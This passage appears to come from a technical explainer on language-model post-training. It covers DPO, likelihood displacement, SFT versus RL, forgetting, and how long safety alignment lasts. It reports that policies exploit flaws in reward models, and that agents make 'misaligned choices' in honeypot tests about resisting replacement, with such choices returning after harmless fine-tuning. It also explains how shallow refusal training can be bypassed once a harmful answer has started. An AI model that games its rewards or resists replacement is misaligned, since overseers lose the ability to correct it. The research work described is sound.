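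A loose anchor is safer when a program checks the answers, since the policy has fewer ways to exploit the check. DeepSeek was more careful with its reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, after finding that longer training with them could lead the model to exploit their flaws. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that even this limited use was feasible only because the earlier stages had already taught the model to reason well.

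### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, the method that moved opinions so strongly in *Value Drifts*, uses the same solution to avoid training a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the language model $\pi_\theta$ directly into the reward model's loss:

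$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before. The reference policy appears in $g$, so the loss depends on how much each response has gained or lost since SFT. There is no separate KL term, because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference policy builds the constraint into the loss. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $g$ is zero for both responses and the loss is 0.69 for every pair.

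The DPO gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

Ideally, the two responses in each pair come from the SFT model that serves as the reference. Developers who use a public dataset may not have that model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest running SFT on the dataset's preferred responses and using the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference. This brings the reference closer to the model that generated the responses.

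### When the preferred response loses probability

DPO compares the change in the preferred response's probability with the change in the rejected one's, so its loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose both responses start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02. The other possible responses have together gained almost 15 percentage points, and the loss doesn't measure their quality.

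*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that after DPO, both preferred and rejected responses became much less probable, even for pairs that were not in the training data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in preferred responses' probability "likelihood displacement".

To find out where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues used prompts in which a model agrees or disagrees with a statement in a single token. They ran SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on one prompt. The table shows how far the preferred answer's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

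| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Gained, with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | none |

The last case is harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing "yes". The other three are worse. A model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

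DPO can raise the score of a token it was not trained to prefer because of how a model scores tokens. The model multiplies a stored vector for each token by a vector for its current internal state. Suppose these vectors have only two components, one for agreement and one for mildness, with "Never" at (−4, 0), "No" at (−3, 1) and "Yes" at (3, 1). To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the internal state along the difference between them, which is (1, 1). This changes the score of "Never" by −4, "No" by −2 and "Yes" by +4. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as intended, but "Yes" is the only token whose score rises.

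The example leaves out the changes that training makes to the stored vectors, which can offset the effect, but it shows why similar pairs are the most dangerous. "No" and "Never" share their main component, disagreement, so it largely cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other, and what remains can point towards a meaning that neither answer has.

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests.

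A fall in a response's probability can also be correct. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single small step of DPO raises a response's probability if the response wins comparisons more often than the model's current probabilities imply, and lowers it if the response wins less often. For example, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons would lose probability if the model already implied a win rate of 80%.

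### Adding the SFT loss back

Some methods, including CPO and RPO, combine a preference loss with ordinary SFT on the preferred response. A simple version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the SFT term counts. In the example where the preferred response fell from 10% to 5%, the SFT term rises from 2.30 to 3.00. With $\alpha$ at 1, the combined loss goes from 3.00 to 3.02, so the change no longer looks like an improvement. If the preferred response had stayed at 10% and only the rejected one had fallen, to 0.2%, the combined loss would be 2.32.

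The extra SFT term has a drawback when the preferred response is only the better of two poor ones. DPO alone can learn from such a pair without treating either response as an example to copy, but the SFT term trains the policy to imitate the preferred response, including its faults. Demonstrations have the same weakness, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs that cause the loss of refusals prevented it more effectively than adding the SFT term. To find these pairs, they sum the model's internal states over each response, which gives a vector $h_w$ for the preferred response and $h_l$ for the rejected one, and compute the score $h_w \cdot h_l - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, so they removed the high-scoring pairs. The SFT term was probably less effective because it leaves the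 misleading pairs in the data and only works against their effect.

### Eight wrong sums

If SFT mainly gets the model started before RL, its demonstrations may not need to be very good. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this on OLMo 2 1B and the GSM8K word problems. They collected wrong answers from an RL-trained model and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and carried their effects through to the end.

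The researchers trained 361 versions of the model, which differed in the type of mistake, its position, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Each version then went through the same RL, with the original problems and correct answers. After SFT alone, accuracy, measured as the share of problems solved in at least one of two attempts, was 43.6% with correct solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After RL, it was about 60% in both cases.

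The worst version scored almost zero after SFT, but RL still brought it to within two points of the version trained on correct solutions. This qualifies the argument about success rates, because RL can apparently build on very rare successes when the problems are fairly easy and training lasts 40,000 steps.

Misra and colleagues also tried SFT on tiny datasets that taught little except the layout. In one, every demonstration was a simple sum with a nonsensical answer, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

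| SFT before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| About 6,900 correct solutions | 60.7% |
| 8 correct sums | 60.9% |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.3% |

Eight wrong sums can't teach a model arithmetic, so their benefit must come from the layout. The grading program accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and without SFT the model's reasoning was badly formatted. Wrong sums probably aren't better than right ones, so the gap of more than eight points between the two small datasets suggests that results vary a lot from run to run, or that the exact examples matter in ways nobody understands yet.

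The accuracy of the 361 versions after SFT had almost no correlation with their accuracy after RL. This is limited evidence, because nearly all of them finished RL within two points of each other, leaving little variation to predict. The study also covers one small model and one set of easy problems.

RL corrected these mistakes because the reward was based on the final answer, so wrong arithmetic lowered it. If the demonstrations had been condescending to users, or had encouraged a habit that the grader doesn't measure, nothing in the reward would have corrected the problem. Developers can tolerate errors in SFT data only where later training will detect them.

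### Why the best SFT score can mislead

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they can learn from RL. Suppose two models each average 40% on ten problems. The first always solves the same four and never solves the other six, while the second has a 40% chance of solving each problem. In GRPO, a model learns from a group of answers to a problem only if the group contains both successes and failures. The first model never produces such a group, but the second almost always does.

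Any SFT method that makes a model more consistent can therefore raise its score and leave RL with less to improve. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on logic puzzles with many variants of the SFT loss, then gave them all the same RL. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the variant with the best score after SFT had the worst after RL, below ordinary SFT. That variant used the usual log loss but trained only on tokens the model already gave a high probability, much like the loss that had helped Li and colleagues' model in mathematics. Scores based on many attempts at each problem didn't reliably predict how the variants ranked after RL either.

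In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. Tokens that start out probable get more weight, which makes them more probable and raises their weight again, while tokens that start out improbable gain little. After training, the model put almost all its probability on a single token in many places where it had previously spread it across several.

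PriFT weights the loss on each demonstrated token using probabilities from a frozen copy of the model as it was before SFT, so training on a token can't increase its weight. One version multiplies the token's loss by its probability under the frozen model. The other keeps the token's full loss if the frozen model's probabilities for that token and all tokens no more probable than it add up to at least one half, and otherwise drops the token.

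Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 mathematics examples with each method, then applied RL with the same settings. The table gives average percentage scores on five tests. "One" is the accuracy of a single attempt, and "any of 16" is the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| SFT method | One, before RL | Any of 16, before RL | One, after RL | Any of 16, after RL |
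|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2 | 55.0 | 42.7 | 70.2 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 36.4 | 57.4 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| PriFT, weighting tokens | 36.7 | 63.8 | 46.2 | 70.2 |
| PriFT, selecting tokens | 39.2 | 65.6 | 47.7 | 67.6 |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning was well ahead of ordinary SFT before RL and behind it afterwards. The gap between the first two columns, 32 points for ordinary SFT and 21 for Dynamic Fine-Tuning, may explain why. The larger gap means that the ordinary SFT model had many more problems it could solve sometimes but not usually. Across the four methods, a larger gap went with a larger gain in single-attempt accuracy from RL, and the order was the same for a smaller Qwen model.

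A high SFT score isn't a bad sign in itself, since the PriFT version with the best single-attempt score before RL also had the best one afterwards. The comparison lacks a model that went straight to RL. Including one would have been useful because ordinary SFT made this model worse than it was before any fine-tuning, when it solved 29.9% of the problems in a single attempt.

Zhang and colleagues designed their own method, PEAR, to prepare a model for RL. It gives each token a weight that depends on the rest of the demonstration:

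$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\beta$ is the teacher that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is the demonstration's length, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. Suppose that after a certain opening step, the teacher's continuation has a probability of 72% for the teacher but only 2% for the student. A student that learns this opening will rarely continue as the teacher did, and may end up somewhere it can't recover from. The weight on the opening is therefore only about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues limit how much any one token can change the weight, because a product of thousands of ratios would otherwise be very unstable.

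On the logic puzzles, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% after PEAR and RL, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT and RL. PEAR raised the 8-billion model's score after RL from 53.3% to 61.7%. In mathematics, it raised average single-attempt accuracy after RL from 39% to 43% for the 4-billion model and from 35% to 41% for the 8-billion model. A simpler version that used only the current token did worse than ordinary SFT for three of the four Qwen3 models.

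The 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs had the largest gain in mathematics, from 14% to 39%. That model had scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's own tests. After further SFT and RL, it scored 1%, or 14% with PEAR. Different test settings may account for some of the decline, but the additional SFT seems to have badly damaged an already good model, and PEAR seems mainly to have reduced the damage.

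PriFT and PEAR both favour demonstrations that the model might have written itself. This suits problems where the model has most of the knowledge and a program can check the answer, but it is less suited to teaching new facts. In the earlier example, the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 60% as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 20%. "Canberra" and the less probable tokens add up to 40%, so the version of PriFT that selects tokens would leave the correct answer out of training. Wang and colleagues list tasks that the starting model knows little about as an open problem. Teaching new behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, raises the same difficulty because the model has to learn responses it would not have chosen.

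## What does supervised fine-tuning erase, and what erases its effects?

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. SFT can erase abilities a model already had, and later training can do the same to what the model learned from SFT.

### The same new skill at a different cost

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets when it learns the same task through SFT and through RL. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. RL rewarded correct answers and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept one correct response per prompt.

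A model can seem to forget less under one training method only because it has learned less. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. With RL, performance on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model got better at the new task. With SFT it fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

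To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers needed a task they could repeat hundreds of times. They used a small network that had learned to recognise both clothing and handwritten digits, and trained it further on the digits alone. The network's answer only had to be odd or even to match the digit shown, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. Many different policies can therefore score perfectly, as in most language tasks.

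The KL divergence from the original network to the fine-tuned one, measured on the digits, best predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL alike, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Developers can measure it on the new task without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

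RL tends to stay closer to the starting model because it learns from responses the model already gives. The earlier model gives "It's Canberra." a probability of 20%, "The capital is Canberra." 30%, and wrong answers the other 50%. SFT on the first answer alone would eventually give it all the probability. In the idealised case that Shenfeld and colleagues analyse, RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions, 40% to 60%. The divergence from the new model to the old is 0.69 after RL, the smallest possible for a model that always answers correctly, compared with 1.61 after SFT. Their proof uses the opposite direction of the divergence from their best predictor of forgetting, but on the digits this direction predicted forgetting almost as well.

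A model can keep its old abilities without RL. When the researchers chose the digit labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew as it learned, preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. SimPO, which also used wrong answers but took all its responses from other sources, had results like SFT's. So the main cause of forgetting in these experiments was training on text unlike the model's own.

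### Mixing in the model's own responses

De la Fuente and Conmy varied the author of the training responses while keeping the content much the same. They took advice that GPT-4.1 had written to show concern for animals and had different models rewrite it. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, scored about 73% on the GPQA Diamond science questions before training, 67% after SFT on its own rewrites, and 60% or less after SFT on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered the score no more than the student's own did, so the teacher's strength does not explain the larger drops.

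GPT-4.1's rewrites did teach the concern for animals more strongly than the student's did. The damage may also affect fewer abilities than the science scores suggest, since a broad knowledge test and a mathematics test showed no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite.

They then turned to real alignment training. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 demonstrations by Claude Opus that follow the spec about impermanence, which Li, Wichers and colleagues had written to stop AI agents from resisting replacement. In some runs they added replay, here 2,956 of Qwen's own responses to general prompts. The table gives science scores and the rate of misaligned choices in the two email honeypots, in per cent.

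| Training | GPQA Diamond | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | about 40 to 46 |
| Claude's demonstrations | 48 | about 2 to 3 |
| Qwen's own demonstrations of the same spec | 61 | 12 |
| Claude's demonstrations, with replay from the start | 69 | 4 |
| Claude's demonstrations, then replay | 71 | 41 |

Replay from the start preserved nearly all of the science score and most of the improvement in behaviour, but the replayed answers had to come from Qwen. When Claude Sonnet answered the same general prompts, the science score stayed low, at 39%. Adding replay afterwards restored the score but brought the misaligned choices back. The exact differences are uncertain because the rows of the table were not all run together, and the late replay result comes from an older series of experiments.

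The model lost part of its score because it left some answers unfinished. In one version of the experiment, the model trained only on Claude's demonstrations gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original. A longer response limit would not have helped, because the responses it finished ended early. It was also less accurate than the original on the questions it completed, so missing final answers can't explain the whole loss.

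### A penalty for leaving the base model

Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, limit forgetting without extra data. Their method, Ambient SFT, adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of a frozen copy of the base model. It compares the two at a high temperature. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every token's score before the softmax, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. In the earlier example, "Sydney" was three times as probable as "Canberra". At a temperature of 2.5 it would be only about 1.6 times as probable. The loss for each token is

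$$-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}_{\mathrm{base}} \,\|\, p^{(T)}_\theta\big)$$

where $p^{(T)}$ means the next-token probabilities at temperature $T$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a temperature of 1, the penalty resists every change equally directly, including the ones SFT is meant to make. As the temperature rises, the divergence shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$, and in the limit only ordinary SFT remains.

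Daras and colleagues tested the method on about 21,000 examples from Olmo 3's instruction data. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Ambient SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 48.5 | 38.7 | 53.5 |
| Programming | 93.1 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| Trivia | 70.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Instruction-following | 56.2 | 77.1 | 71.7 |

Ambient SFT prevented most of the losses but taught instruction-following less well. Choosing a separate temperature for each source in the dataset raised the instruction-following score to 78.6% and kept most of the other gains. Ordinary SFT involves the same trade-off. In another experiment, training for six passes through the data instead of two raised instruction-following from 71.0% to 80.8%, but every other score fell, and mathematics dropped from 37.3% to 30.0%.

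The high temperature may matter less than the frozen copy. For the smallest model, a penalty with a temperature of 1 improved on ordinary SFT by an average of 17.0%, compared with 20.3% for Ambient SFT. The temperature mattered more clearly in training for long reasoning, where Ambient SFT did slightly better than ordinary SFT but the penalty at a temperature of 1 did worse. All these tests measure abilities. A penalty for leaving the base model could also make it harder to teach refusals or other behavior that the base model lacks, but Daras and colleagues did not test this.

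### Harmless training can undo alignment

The failure of late replay suggested that alignment might not survive ordinary further training. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on two Qwen3-32B models released by Li, Wichers and colleagues, one trained on demonstrations alone and one midtrained. They gave both models more SFT on general prompts paired with Qwen's own answers, which were harmless and unrelated to the spec.

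Both models' science scores rose, but they also made more misaligned choices. At its worst point, the model trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen, while the midtrained model had lost 39%. For example, if the original misbehaved in 40% of cases and alignment training had cut this to 10%, these losses would raise the rate to about 36% and 22%, respectively. Each model had only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Mixing in replay during alignment training also made the aligned behaviour last longer than training on demonstrations alone did.

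A developer who watched only the science scores would have thought the model was improving. Both changes probably happened because the general answers showed how Qwen behaved before its alignment training. Imitating them moves the model back towards that earlier version, which was better at science and worse behaved.

### Alignment that lasted through RL

Kutasov and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

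- one with SFT on general chats and agent tasks
- one with documents about Claude's constitution, followed by the same SFT
- one with the documents, followed by high-quality demonstrations of harmless behaviour
- one with the documents, followed by demonstrations that answered questions about the model's values and beliefs

All four versions then went through RL on tasks that targeted harmlessness. Those that were better aligned at the start kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad conduct and in behaving admirably. A scaled-down run of Anthropic's usual alignment training had reduced misaligned choices only slightly before levelling off, so RL evidently did not make up for weaker training beforehand.

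This shows that careful SFT and document training can still matter after RL, but it is an easy test of durability because the rewards favoured the same kind of behaviour that the earlier training had taught. A model that keeps its lead in this test could still lose it during long training on mathematics or code.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety can be fragile partly because it may depend on only the first few tokens of each response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured this for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the base model's and the safety-trained model's predictions for each token of the answer. The divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the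 safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

Even a model without safety training gives far fewer harmful answers when its response starts with the opening words of a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its response with a phrase such as "I cannot", this fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by making such an opening very probable and changing little else.

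Neither SFT nor RL naturally teaches a model to stop once it has started to comply with a harmful request. People who write demonstrations refuse at once, so the data contain no responses that start to comply and then stop. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise. DAgger addresses the same gap in driving, where expert demonstrations don't show how to recover after the car drifts out of its lane.

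Qi and colleagues propose training models on examples of recovering from the start of a harmful answer. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on refusals that follow such a start. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part. To protect its other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, much like replay. When a response already contained the start of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content about half the time, and the retrained one less than 5% of the time. The retrained model's general helpfulness fell only slightly.

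They also tried protecting the first few tokens during later fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient for each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the model before this fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the reward model's loss, and $\beta_t$ is large for the first five tokens and small afterwards. The weight starts at 1. Once a token has become ten times as probable as it was, the weight is 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2 and 0.89 if it is 0.1. Early tokens therefore stop changing soon, while later ones remain free to learn the new task.

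Ordinary SFT on harmless conversation summaries raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. SFT that protected the opening of the model's answers raised it only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma's rate hardly changed even with ordinary SFT, so safety-trained models differ in how easily fine-tuning weakens their safety.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state still registers harmfulness deep into a response, most clearly when researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model may therefore recognise that an answer is harmful and still continue it. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow, trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond. The trained model then differs from one without this training throughout the assessment, with the largest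 difference near the decision.

Early tokens explain the lost alignment in Qwen3-32B less convincingly. The honeypots used to test it measure what an agent does after reading emails and reasoning at length, and a fixed refusal at the start would have little effect on that.

### Why narrow training wears off

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a more general account. It defines a model's alignment as the probability that it gives an acceptable response, and derives how a small SFT step changes that probability. Using the same approach as Ren and Sutherland, it splits the change into a driving force and a rebound force. The driving force depends on whether the new data resemble the model's acceptable or unacceptable responses. The rebound force depends only on the model's current predictions and on how its examples influence one another.

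The rebound comes from the part of the SFT gradient that lowers scores in proportion to the model's own probabilities. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the scores of similar ones, the rebound force at a given position is

$$-s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_j b_j^2$$

Here $s$ is the probability of an acceptable response, $a_i$ is the share of token $i$ among acceptable responses, and $b_j$ is the share of token $j$ among unacceptable ones. A negative value pulls the model away from alignment. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, always opening its refusals with one word and its harmful answers with another. The force is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. If the refusals used ten different opening words equally often, the force would be −0.09 + 0.1 = 0.01, or almost zero.

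Huang and colleagues tested the prediction that the effects of narrow training wear off faster. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to respond safely, using four datasets that ranged from one fixed template to responses in many styles. Then they trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. Models that had learned from narrower data lost their safety faster, even when they were compared from the same starting level of safety and the new data had nothing to do with safety.

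A few steps of training on good responses also removed most of the misalignment from models trained on bad ones, but some effect of the earlier training remained. When the researchers trained a model one way, reversed the training until its behaviour was back to the starting level, and then repeated the first stage, the model learned faster the second time. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster it relearned. A model that no longer seems misaligned may therefore become misaligned again after very little further training, and tests of its behaviour wouldn't reveal this.

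The experiments fit the theory but don't measure the forces directly, because measuring them would be impractical in models this large. The derivation also relies on Ren and Sutherland's assumption that the influence between examples is stable, so it may not describe the much longer training of a production model.

### Reconciling persistence with loss

Claude and Qwen probably differed largely because their later training had different aims. Harmlessness RL kept rewarding what Claude had learned, while the general prompts did nothing to reinforce Qwen's new behaviour. RL also trains a model on its own current responses, which are mostly aligned if the model is, whereas Qwen was trained on answers written in its old manner. If the pattern in *RL's Razor* holds for values as well as abilities, RL should also change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does.

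Earlier training may also affect how long alignment lasts. Three of the four Claude versions had trained on documents about the constitution, and training on documents also made Qwen's alignment last longer. Such documents describe a character in many settings and forms, so they should produce broader behaviour than chat responses that resemble each other.

Other evidence also suggests that the effects of SFT persist, with some qualifications. In *Value Drifts*, opinions from SFT mostly survived preference training that rarely contradicted them, but Qwen lost its alignment even though nothing in the data contradicted it. Google DeepMind found that Gemini models had similar safety scores before and after RL and the other later stages, though those stages may have included more safety training. A more decisive test would train the two Qwen models with RL on mathematics or code for a long time,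 with no reward for good conduct. De la Fuente and Conmy call this an important next question, since their own experiments cover only SFT.
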